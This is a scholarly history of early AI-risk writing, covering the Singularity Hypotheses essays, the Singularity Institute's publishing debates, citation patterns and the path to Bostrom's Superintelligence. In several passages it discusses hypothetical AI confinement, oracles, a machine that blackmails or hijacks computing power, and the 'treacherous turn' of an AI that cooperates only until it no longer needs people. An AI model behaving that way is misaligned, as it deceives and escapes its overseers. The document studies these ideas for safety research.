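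The editors gave contributors fifteen questions, aiming to turn the singularity into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". The topics include the conditions for an intelligence explosion, whether IQ scores will keep rising, and what a brain emulation would experience. Seventeen of the nineteen essays have a short response by another writer, and four of those have two, for a total of 21. The essayists did not reply to the responses.

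### Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, that if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would be enormously beneficial. They define intelligence as the power to achieve goals in many different areas, divided by the resources used. They say they don't assume that AI must be conscious or that computers will keep getting faster at the usual rate.

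Their case for the first claim begins by admitting that nobody forecasts technology well over such periods. As a starting point they suggest a simple model. Imagine a coin toss each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, with AI arriving if the coin lands the right way. A coin with a 10 per cent chance of success would have failed 56 times in a row with a probability of only 0.3 per cent, so that coin is unlikely. One with a 1 per cent chance would have done so 57 per cent of the time. If every possible chance of success is equally likely at the outset, the standard formula for this problem (Laplace's rule of succession) gives the probability of AI in the 88 years from 2012 to 2100 as

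1 − 57/145 ≈ 61 per cent.

The same calculation would give 61 per cent for any invention that people had tried and failed to produce for 56 years, including an impossible one. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore adjust for other evidence. Progress might slow if the easy discoveries run out, society collapses or people decide against AI. It might speed up through better hardware, larger datasets, commercial demand or a race to be first. They also cite better algorithms, using the example of chess. Deep Blue played at the world champion's level in 1997 using 1.5 trillion instructions a second, and by 2003 Deep Junior needed a hundredth of that.

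They also count Hutter's AIXI and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as breakthroughs, which now looks like a mistake, since the most capable systems came from neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. They came closer to anticipating this when they remarked that large datasets had done more for speech recognition and translation than clever hand-written algorithms. They conclude that it would be wrong to be 90 per cent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They call this estimate reasonable but "not scientific".

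For the second claim, they list the advantages a digital mind would have over a brain. It could fill a warehouse, whereas evolution limited the brain to fewer than 100 billion neurons. Its signals could travel much faster than the 75 metres a second of signals in nerve fibres, and it could carry out long sequences of steps quickly. Its owners could edit it precisely and copy it along with everything it had learned. If one copy became 10 per cent better at earning money, they could replace all the others with it. Copies with the same goals would also avoid many of the conflicts that hamper human organisations.

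These advantages explain how AI could overtake people, but an explosion also requires the AI to improve AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon expect it to have a motive for this, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. They borrow Hanson's explanation of why the speedup might come late and suddenly. Suppose machines do their share of AI research almost instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed. If the machines' share rises from 50 to 51 per cent, research goes from 2 times to 2.04 times its original speed. If it rises from 98 to 99 per cent, research goes from 50 to 100 times its original speed. This is a useful warning against extrapolating from the early stages of automation, but it leaves out experiments and chip production, which stay slow even if machines do the thinking. It also doesn't establish that each improvement would lead to another of similar size. Muehlhauser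 and Salamon mostly refer readers to Chalmers for that, so their argument has the same weak point as his.

They recommend "differential intellectual progress", advancing the research that reduces risk faster than the research that increases it. Confining an AI or limiting it to answering questions might provide more time, but another team could soon build something less safe. They think Goertzel's AI Nanny would be almost as hard to build as a Friendly AI, because its makers would face the same problems of specifying goals and keeping them stable.

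LessWrong readers reviewed the chapter in public while it was with the book's anonymous referees. The readers' contributions can therefore be checked, though the referees' are unknown. In the discussion under *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, one reader pointed out that by the chapter's own definition, extra hardware gives a machine more power but not more intelligence. The printed chapter concedes this in a footnote. Another reader suggested new wording for a passage on why everyone who decides whether to fund safety research is already making a forecast, and the printed text follows that wording closely. A third objection, that copies think alike and so a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics, led to no visible change.

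In the printed response, Hanson repeats his view that the conflict between people and machines is a conflict between generations, and adds that such conflicts grow as human capacities and values change faster. He uses the term "value totalitarians" for people who would hold back progress until they can fix their descendants' values. Their plan would require every AI team to agree on the right values, or the first successful team to stop all the others.

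Muehlhauser and Salamon partly anticipated this in a footnote on Hanson's earlier comments, where they reply that previous conflicts between generations didn't threaten the whole species. That is a real difference, and children also inherit much of their parents' nature, which a machine might not. Hanson's argument about power is stronger, because a group able to prevent every unsafe AI in the world would itself be dangerous, and the chapter doesn't discuss who would restrain it.

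### Why simple moral rules fail

In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm ask what would happen if a very capable machine adopted one of the moral theories philosophers have proposed. They call the machine a "superoptimizer" and avoid the word "intelligence", because people associate intelligence with modesty and honesty.

Muehlhauser and Helm ask readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", an enormously powerful being that takes every instruction literally, like the golem of Jewish folklore. It will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. The table gives some of the instructions they consider and the results they fear.

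| Instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | The machine fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | It painlessly kills everyone |
| Satisfy human desires | It rewires people to want only something easy, such as lying on the ground |
| Never harm a human | It has no permitted option when every choice, including doing nothing, harms somebody |
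| Learn right and wrong from examples | It picks up an accidental pattern in the examples |

For the last row, they tell the story of the army's neural network and the tanks as fact, citing Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that the story might be apocryphal, so they were less careful on this point in the refereed chapter than he had been.

Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they can't show every moral theory would fail, and they list more than ten they don't examine. They rely instead on evidence that people don't know what they value. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed women. The researchers sometimes handed back the photograph of the other woman, and most of the men didn't notice and explained why they had preferred her. Research also suggests that several brain systems compete to value each option, some by planning ahead and others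 by repeating whatever worked before.

In "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics", Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm propose giving the machine the values people would have after reflection, an approach that includes Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". They hope neuroscientists might find something like a consistent utility function in the brain's planning system. The proposal is very speculative, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whose values to extrapolate, by what method, or whether different people's extrapolated values would agree.

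The table is persuasive against any single rule that a powerful machine maximises without limit, but less so against machines that are uncertain about their goals, like Dewey's, or that pursue them only up to a point. The genie's literalness also combines two problems. A machine may fail to understand what people meant, which has become less likely as AI has got better at interpreting ordinary language, or it may understand but have no goal of doing it, which remains a serious worry.

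### The sceptical chapters

The last part of the book contains six sceptical chapters. Most attack the argument that technological progress has long been speeding up, will continue to do so for several decades, and will transform human life as a result. Eden and colleagues call this the Argument from Acceleration. Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, dates the transformation to about 2045.

The futurist Theodore Modis argues that growth in nature and technology follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. On the standard version of this curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. The rate is 99 per cent of its original value at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and 90 per cent at 10 per cent. So early data can't distinguish an S-curve from an endless exponential. Modis is right that Kurzweil can't simply extend the exponential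 trend, but Modis also needs a way to locate the ceiling, and a ceiling well above the human level would leave room for superintelligence.

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, who study the mind and cognition, think that progress is already slowing down, including in AI and neuroscience. The best evidence against them was in the same book, where Schmidhuber reported that neural networks, which soon transformed the field, had begun to match people in pattern-recognition contests. Schmidhuber also found that the gaps between major events in history shrink towards zero within a few decades, but he asked whether this only reflects how people remember the past. His doubt helps the sceptics, because any list of milestones will seem to accelerate if people remember recent events in more detail.

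Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compare belief in the singularity to fideism, the view that religious faith needs no support from reason. They argue that believers lack both a sound deductive argument and good empirical evidence, not that the singularity won't happen. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot similarly sees the singularity movement as a modern form of the religious hope for a new age. Her comparison may explain why some believers are overconfident, but a belief held for bad reasons can still be true. The charge of fideism is harder to answer, particularly for Muehlhauser and Salamon, who concede that their forecast isn't scientific. Their best defence is that nobody can avoid forecasting, since ignoring the risk also assumes something about when AI will come.

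The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating. He measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through it per unit of mass, and by this measure brains, societies and machines are the most complex things on Earth. He sees no reason to think that the next step will matter more than earlier ones, such as the origin of life. That may be true on a cosmic scale, but the next step might still replace humans.

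The remaining sceptical chapter is Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman's report on a panel of the main American association for AI. The panel was optimistic about specific advances but highly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI. The panel's views show how far the AGI conferences were from mainstream opinion, but the report is short and gives the panel's conclusions with few arguments for readers to examine.

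The website for *Singularity Hypotheses* reproduces a review by the sociologist Ted Goertzel, who had a family connection to the book through his son, Ben Goertzel. He complained that many of the sceptics "demolish straw men" and aim at Kurzweil's popular work. The complaint is largely fair. Muehlhauser and Salamon say they don't assume exponential trends, and they refer readers to Modis and to Plebe and Perconti for the alternatives. Someone could accept those two sceptical chapters and still think that a self-improving AI would be dangerous.

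### Short responses and the missing replies

Some of the best criticism is in responses of a page or two. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argued that an intelligence explosion is likely once an AI is smart enough to understand its own design. The futurist Peter Bishop pointed out that people don't understand their own design, and might build an AI without understanding its design. If the AI were a large neural network, perhaps nobody, including the AI, would understand it. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI would redesign itself as an engineer would, but a weaker one if the AI could improve its successors by trial and error, as people do when they train neural networks.

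Another exchange suffered from the lack of a reply. The engineer Itamar Arel argued that an AI driven by rewards would inevitably come into conflict with people. In his model, the agent values the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expects. Suppose its reward rises permanently from 1 to 2, and each new reward moves its expectation halfway towards the current level. Its satisfaction then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on, until it needs another increase. The model implies that the agent never stays content, but not that it must harm people to get more reward.

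The philosopher William Rapaport answered that people also seek their own well-being and have found ways to limit the damage. He argued that any truly general intelligence would understand language and reason, so people could hope to negotiate with it. Thirty pages earlier, Muehlhauser and Salamon had explained that negotiation might fail, because if machines did everything better than people, people could no more negotiate with them than chimpanzees can with humans. Rapaport didn't address this argument because he was responding to Arel, who had no space to bring it up.

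In the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium, all 26 commentaries addressed the same article by Chalmers, who had to defend it, so readers could see which objections made him change his case. The sceptics in the Springer book had whole chapters to develop their own arguments, but they could choose whom to argue against, and most chose Kurzweil. Vinge answered three of the six sceptical chapters, while none of the sceptics responded to Muehlhauser and Salamon. David Wood, who chaired London Futurists, welcomed the book in a review on the group's website but found the contributors often "speaking right past each other".

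## The dispute over whether to publish in journals

Singularity Institute staff wrote two chapters of *Singularity Hypotheses* while disagreeing about whether academic publishing was worth the effort. Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote both chapters, publicly changed his mind about this twice in fifteen months on LessWrong, where readers made many of the better arguments on both sides.

### Muehlhauser's advice

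In March 2011, Muehlhauser published *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation at the time). He had recently left a job in IT to write about Friendly AI and had no post at the institute. He had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave ethically, and thought it still lagged behind where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. He partly blamed the institute, which after ten years had no article in an established peer-reviewed journal.

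He gave four reasons to change this. First, donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article. Second, the institute would look less like a cult. Third, short, well-referenced papers would save its staff from repeatedly explaining why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness. Fourth, capable researchers who had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky might start to help. A reader then pointed out that inviting criticism should be the main purpose and that he had left it out, so he added it to the post as a fifth reason. When he listed his reasons again in December, he did not include this one, the only one of the five that depended on the institute having something to learn from its critics.

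He advised authors to learn the style by reading hundreds of journal articles, because written guides don't teach enough. He said a paper should open with a brief overview of its field, separate the main questions, and explain which it will answer and why the existing answers fall short. It should use the field's terms or argue for replacing them. He also recommended sending a third draft to the philosophers whose work the paper discusses, who would probably reply within a month or two because they get so little attention.

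Muehlhauser advised choosing a journal by topic. A paper on designing an AI's goals could go to *Minds and Machines* or *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, one on what superintelligence means for moral theory to *Ethics* or *Utilitas*, and a new method based on Yudkowsky's decision theory to *Decision Analysis*. He suggested that beginners try less prestigious journals first or start with a book review. He admitted that he had never published in a philosophy journal himself and was passing on what published authors had told him. The easiest way to get published, he wrote, was to be a well-published academic at a major university or to co-author with one.

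Yudkowsky objected that he wanted to reach the general public and competent AI researchers, not philosophers. He suspected that after every journal article, somebody would have to write a second essay for people who actually wanted to understand the idea. He had tried one of the papers Muehlhauser recommended, by the philosopher David Sobel, and given up after a couple of pages. Muehlhauser agreed that Sobel's paper wasn't a good model to follow, but replied that the AI researchers Yudkowsky had in mind read *Minds and Machines*, and that Bostrom wrote clearly for journals. Yudkowsky conceded that Bostrom did, and accepted that his own "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" needed rewriting.

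Another reader doubted that unfamiliar language was keeping academics away, arguing that *Time* had mentioned Friendly AI, so any interested specialist in machine ethics could look it up. Muehlhauser answered that academics have far more to read than they have time for, and that one who opened Yudkowsky's 2004 document would recognise a familiar type of theory, see no reply to the well-known objections, and stop reading. The reader, who had known only Yudkowsky's terms, then searched for the philosophers' terms and found that some of the reader's own objections to Yudkowsky were already standard in the literature. This is the best evidence in the discussion for Muehlhauser's advice on vocabulary.

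### The case against journals

In April, Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, learned why the institute didn't push harder to publish, and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which is only a few lines long. In December, just after becoming executive director, he expanded on it in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*.

He argued that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and the preprints on Bostrom's website than read the journals. He also said that reviewers were biased and disliked anything that sounded weird, that journals took between four months and two years to publish, and that much of an author's work came after acceptance, when adjusting sentences took dozens of hours. He estimated that the institute had ideas for 30 to 40 papers but lacked people to write them up. If each paper took 50 hours of adjustment, 40 papers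 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work, which was a lot for a small research team whose member Muehlhauser had just moved into management.

The argument about readership is weaker than it looks, because authors can post a preprint and also publish in a journal. One reader noted that Bostrom's preprints presumably later appeared in journals. A preprint also removes most of the harm from delay, since anyone interested can read it in the meantime. The remaining objections are the time authors must spend on journal publication and reviewers' resistance to novelty.

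Muehlhauser thought the institute could avoid both by working through established academics, as Carl Shulman was already doing. A reader asked whether a paper Shulman co-authored wouldn't count as publishing in a journal. Muehlhauser replied that Shulman had mostly appeared in the acknowledgements. The institute could influence the literature this way with few resources, but it would gain little of the credibility he had wanted in March.

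Muehlhauser's model for faster research was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers put an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments and solved a harder problem that included the original one. Muehlhauser thought the institute had done something similar, if more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory and LessWrong readers proposed solutions.

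That comparison works for problems whose solutions experts can check line by line, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence that way. The Polymath participants also included two Fields Medalists, so outsiders had reason to take the result seriously before any referee saw it. Readers of the April post had argued over the similar case of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in papers he posted online. One asked whether anyone would have noticed the proof without Perelman's reputation as a mathematician. Most of the institute's writers had no such reputation among academics.

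Other readers defended refereeing itself. One argued that a detailed list of criticisms usually turns a fairly good paper into a really good one. The same reader thought people were right to trust refereed work more when reading outside their own field, because they depend on specialists to notice when an author has misdescribed a theory or reviewed the literature selectively. A mathematician added that even in mathematics, where researchers routinely post preprints, people are somewhat more likely to read one that a major journal has accepted. Academics can also take a claim more seriously if they can cite a published paper for it, even if they first came across it elsewhere.

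The evidence about what academics read was mixed. The introduction to a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, which had one of the world's top-ranked philosophy departments, named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI*. But one reader noticed that Yudkowsky's two chapters in the Oxford volume had already overtaken his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning in Google Scholar citations. Citation counts cover far more academics than one dissertation does, although the chapters and the online introduction are on different subjects.

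By December, Muehlhauser had concluded that most of the institute's output should be blog posts and working papers, with a journal version whenever it took little effort and caused little delay. He also thought some results should stay private, because a textbook on Friendly AI shouldn't teach people how to build highly dangerous systems. He was glad that the Future of Humanity Institute published in journals. A reader had suggested this division of labour between the two institutes in April.

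### Karnofsky's critique

This policy made it harder for outsiders to judge the Singularity Institute, as became clear when GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, declined to recommend it. Many people had asked GiveWell to look at the institute. On 11 May 2012, GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained the decision on LessWrong in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

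Karnofsky had read most of what the institute had written and found its arguments too vague to refute. He had three main objections. He thought that even an AI with a carefully checked "Friendly" goal would probably end in disaster. He considered the institute's picture of the future too specific to be likely. He also thought it had ignored the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which only displays its results. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it isn't designed to trick the driver into taking it.

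Supporters had referred him to academic papers for an answer to the last objection, but he found none there. Omohundro's conference paper defines AI as a system with goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter briefly considers an AI that only answers questions, and cites the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which treats such a system as an agent in a box. All three papers were supposed to go through some form of academic review, yet they take for granted a premise that an analyst at a charity evaluator saw as the main weakness. Reviewers who work on the same subject may share its assumptions.

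Karnofsky was equally critical of the institute's credentials. He saw no qualifications or achievements that suited its staff to the task. They seemed to publish little per person and to spend more time writing LessWrong posts and teaching people to think rationally. Given how much was at stake if the institute was right, he expected more impressive people to endorse it. Supporters had named Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but after watching them speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions for safety. A clear public statement from either man supporting the institute's actual arguments would have shifted Karnofsky's view somewhat.

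Muehlhauser had read a draft and accepted much of it. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or were mistakes the institute had never answered in clear writing. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson and ended up with very little, even after guessing at the missing steps.

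Muehlhauser answered that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He thought it more impressive that the latest edition of the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro but not the much larger field of machine ethics. That shows the textbook's authors had noticed the work, which is less than an endorsement. He also quoted Bostrom on the advantage of having one organisation inside academia and one outside. Oxford could attract postdoctoral researchers, policymakers and journalists, while the institute could hire people with unusual backgrounds and run projects like LessWrong. This explains why the institute didn't need Oxford's credentials, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's question of how a donor could tell whether its staff were any good. Karnofsky later replied that the broader the institute's mission became, the more evidence of its quality donors would need.

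In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one commenter with inside knowledge said the institute had scored participants in its visiting fellows programme on the votes their LessWrong posts received and on writing conference papers. Another told Muehlhauser that his papers looked more like outreach than research because the points they argued for were so obvious. The commenter still thought the papers might be worth writing, since journalists call people with publications when they need an expert.

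### What the papers were for

Muehlhauser largely accepted that description in June 2012, after a LessWrong contributor argued that papers were a terrible place to discuss subjects like Friendly AI because they were slow, few people read them, and academia selected for conformity. Muehlhauser replied that hardly any of the discussion took place in papers. He said he had just covered more ground in three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the researcher Paul Christiano than a 20-page paper could, because the four shared a lot of background that nobody had written up. He wrote that advancing the theory was "not what papers are for" and that nobody was waiting for papers before doing so.

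Muehlhauser wanted papers to record that background so that the staff didn't have to explain it to each interested person. Papers could also reach busy people who use peer review to decide what to read, and show that the institute was capable of serious research. He found that writing them forced him to be clear and to connect his claims to existing evidence. In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, by contrast, he thought every other paragraph had five possible interpretations. He hadn't thought to list original research as a purpose and later declined to add it, though he said papers sometimes produced it.

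His critic suggested that a well-organised blog post with references would do the same job. Muehlhauser answered that such a post would take nearly as much work as a paper, and that Yudkowsky found this kind of writing very difficult. Another reader thought this difficulty was a good reason for him to practise. The critic also asked who had joined the community because of a paper. Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had come to the subject through one of Bostrom's papers, and said he didn't yet have permission to name others.

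Muehlhauser now disagreed with both of his 2011 posts. Since writing them, he had been through refereeing with the two Springer chapters. He had used the helpful comments and ignored the rest, and thought the chapters were significantly better as a result. He had also become less worried about the time refereeing could take. The critic knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year getting something published. Muehlhauser answered much of his own December complaint by pointing out that students' careers can depend on particular journals, while the institute's researchers could go elsewhere if a journal demanded 30 hours of pointless revisions.

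This division between papers and private discussion meant that referees could test only the background. The newest ideas stayed in conversations and on mailing lists that few outside experts followed, and he didn't address this drawback.

### What the institute published

In 2012 the LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk* listed five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's research fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011, and gave a forecast of eight for 2012 alone. A later update listed what had come out. The table sorts both lists by type.

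| Type of publication | 2000–2011 | Expected in 2012 | Appeared in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Book chapters | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Conference papers | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The total matched the forecast only because four conference papers made up for four delayed book chapters. Both of Muehlhauser's Springer chapters were late, which supports his warning about delay. Kaj Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of the eight publications that appeared, though the institute did not hire him as a research fellow until late that year.

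The post counts Yudkowsky's two chapters in the Oxford volume and Shulman and Bostrom's commentary on Chalmers as peer reviewed, although the editors of those collections don't mention any referees. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how many pieces academic editors accepted than of how many went through ordinary refereeing. Even so, the institute had four journal articles in one year, after twelve years without any.

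The Singularity Institute still didn't make publishing in journals its priority. According to its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the money from selling the Singularity Summit would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky his next task was to write up the field's unsolved problems quickly, and suggested posting the first draft on Facebook.

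### One argument online and in print

In his March 2011 post, Muehlhauser used "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" to show how an online text would have to change for a journal. He and Louie Helm then made many of those changes in their Springer chapter on machine ethics.

Yudkowsky had introduced his central term, "volition", with a puzzle in which somebody guesses that a diamond is in box A when it is really in box B. He used the term for the sense in which this person wants box B. Philosophers already had the vocabulary to say that the person wants the diamond as an end, chooses box A as a means, and would choose box B if fully informed. Muehlhauser found other private terms in the document, such as "spread" for uncertainty and "muddle" for inconsistency.

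There is also a gap in the argument, which the standard terms make clear. Yudkowsky used "extrapolated" both for correcting the choice of box and for finding what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In the second case, a person's ends may change as well. An AI can correct the choice of box if it knows where the diamond is, but to work out what someone would want after becoming a better person, it also needs a standard for which changes are improvements. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but said that the document didn't go into enough detail to need it.

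The printed chapter is more modest. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend "ideal preference theories", the established name for the family of theories that includes Yudkowsky's proposal, only as a promising approach. Yudkowsky's document contains no citations, whereas the chapter draws on moral philosophy, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics. These additions changed the substance of the case, because Muehlhauser and Helm could point to experiments where Yudkowsky had relied on readers' intuitions about how complicated their wishes are. But the academic form didn't make them more careful throughout, since they used the tank story uncritically.

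Different people wrote these two texts eight years apart, so the academic form can't account for every difference. Muehlhauser's writing from 2012 is a fairer test of tone. In the chapter with Salamon, he concedes that their forecast isn't scientific. In his reply to Karnofsky, he wrote that AI was probably the first existential risk people would have to face, and that unless they tried as hard as they could to build Friendly AI, they would almost certainly get the unfriendly kind. To show how easy humans are to kill, he described a man named John, who dies if somebody cuts off his air or pokes him with a sharp stick. He also said that he could share only "the tiniest fraction" of his evidence about timing in a blog post, whereas a referee would have had to ask for the rest.

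## Who cited these publications and what followed

One of Muehlhauser's reasons for publishing in journals was to reach capable researchers who may never have heard of Yudkowsky. Citations are the most convenient evidence of whether the papers reached them, although people also cite papers they disagree with or have barely read.

### What the citation counts measure

In August 2026 the Australian National University's catalogue showed 427 citations for Chalmers's 2010 article. The figure comes from SciVal, which draws on Scopus, a commercial index of academic literature. Bostrom's 2012 paper had 167 citations in May 2026 according to Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers (DOIs) for academic publications. The two services count different things, so the ratio between these figures doesn't measure the papers' relative influence.

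Crossref relies on publishers to deposit their reference lists, and on matching each reference to a DOI. It misses most citations in blog posts and reports, and is unreliable for works without a DOI. Scopus covers a selected set of journals, books and proceedings. PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, mostly finds citations by philosophers. Google Scholar usually gives the highest totals because it also counts theses, preprints and papers on personal websites.

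Citation counts are also harder to interpret because databases may count different versions of the same work separately. In February 2025, PhilPapers showed 70 citations for Chalmers on its record for the 2016 reprint, which is separate from its record for the journal article. Russell and Norvig's bibliography lists Omohundro's 2008 paper under a workshop at the AGI conference, while others cite the main proceedings or a 2007 talk with a different title.

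The totals also don't show how many citations came before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), so looking at who cited these publications is more useful. The early literature came from a small group. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, compiled in 2012, lists 2004 works by Bostrom, Goertzel, Posner and Yudkowsky. All four had also worked on *Global Catastrophic Risks* or commented on a draft for it.

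PhilPapers names later philosophers who cited Chalmers's reprint while pursuing their own questions. Christian List wrote about group agency and AI in 2021. Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 article in *Ethics* defends "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a modest benefit that is guaranteed. Thorstad cited Chalmers to attack the argument. A few names out of 70 can't establish a trend, but they show that the article reached philosophers who had not contributed to this literature.

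### Two editions of a textbook

AI researchers took up the arguments earlier than most philosophers. Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper in the third edition of their textbook in 2009, a year after both came out. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), a LessWrong post, reported that 1,200 universities used the book. Russell and Norvig listed six risks of AI. They gave five a paragraph or two each and spent three and a half pages on the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

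In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described three ways AI could end the human race. An AI might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile-defence system detects an attack that isn't happening. Its designers might give it the wrong goal, such as minimising human suffering, which it could achieve by killing everyone. Or it might learn to behave in ways nobody intended, which they considered the most serious danger and the only one unique to AI. Muehlhauser and Helm used the suffering example in their 2012 chapter, so the textbook and the papers may have influenced each other.

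Russell and Norvig did not describe Yudkowsky's proposal very accurately. They called the challenge one of "mechanism design", meaning that people should let AI systems evolve under checks and balances. A LessWrong reader objected that Yudkowsky had proposed nothing of the kind. This seems right, since his chapter is mainly about giving one AI a good goal that it keeps as it modifies itself. Another reader replied that an introductory textbook needn't be so precise, but the first pointed out that Russell and Norvig had spent five pages explaining mechanism design in an earlier chapter. The first reader nevertheless preferred the textbook's idea, and thought Yudkowsky had dismissed solutions with many agents too quickly.

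By the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig presented the problem in their own voice in the introductory chapter. They wrote that AI researchers had usually assumed people could give a machine a complete and correct objective, and that this was probably the wrong model for the long run. They also improved their account of Omohundro. In 2009 they had written that even an innocuous chess program might endanger society, but now they described a chess machine "intelligent enough to reason and act beyond the confines of the chessboard", which might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power. Adding that condition avoids the objection that an ordinary chess program has no information about anything outside the game.

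Their solution is a machine that pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. Suppose such a machine thinks that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 points to its owner or to cost them 20. Acting immediately has an expected value of −5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine lets an owner who knows the answer decide whether to stop it, it expects

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

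A machine that was certain would gain nothing by leaving the decision to its owner. The calculation depends on the owner knowing what they want, and Russell and Norvig acknowledge that people's preferences may not be consistent.

They still cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro as early sources of the concern, but also quoted similar warnings from Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. They attributed the spread of the concern to advances in deep learning, to books such as *Superintelligence*, and to public statements by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Martin Rees and Elon Musk.

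### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

The papers had a more direct effect on the first large survey of proposals for dealing with the danger. In *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for comments. Many readers responded, and in 2013 the institute released a version with more than 250 references. The LessWrong post *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* announced this version, which no longer had Muehlhauser as a co-author.

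*Physica Scripta*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, received Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) in April 2014, accepted it in November and published it online in December. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposed responses into action by society, external constraints on an AI, and internal designs that would make it safe. For the medium term they favoured regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, AIs that only answer questions, and deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation. For the long term they favoured human-like designs and AIs that learn people's values. Several of these ideas had already appeared in Chalmers, Dewey and the paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.

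Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey made a scattered literature much easier to find. It also stated one claim more strongly than its source had. Muehlhauser and Helm had conceded that they couldn't show every moral theory would fail. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited them and wrote that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine adopted it.

The survey also gave some unrefereed work an academic audience. A published correction to its reference list contains more than 300 works, 33 of which Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard or Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote. Eight are by Yudkowsky, and seven of those are web pages, blog posts or files on the institute's website. A researcher who wanted an academic source for an idea Yudkowsky had published online could now cite *Physica Scripta*.

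The journal labelled the survey an "Invited Comment", which suggests that the editors wanted a piece on the subject before they saw this one, though the seven months between submission and acceptance left time for review. Sotala gave MIRI as his affiliation, and Yampolskiy had written about confinement, one of the proposals that the survey recommends, in a commentary on Chalmers.

### How the papers became a book

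Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, while *Physica Scripta* was still considering the survey. Sotala and Yampolskiy added a footnote calling the book an important work and saying they hadn't had time to take it into account.

Much of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* grew out of the earlier publications. Its seventh chapter shares its title, "The superintelligent will", with his 2012 paper and presents the same two theses. Bostrom also used his work with Shulman on whether the evolution of intelligence depended on luck, his work with Armstrong and Sandberg on question-answering AI, and Dewey's idea of an agent that learns what to value. The 2012 paper's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips reappears in the book with a target of one million. The example of an agent that cooperates with people only until it no longer needs them became the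 basis of what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

The book also has a more explicit account of how fast intelligence might grow:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

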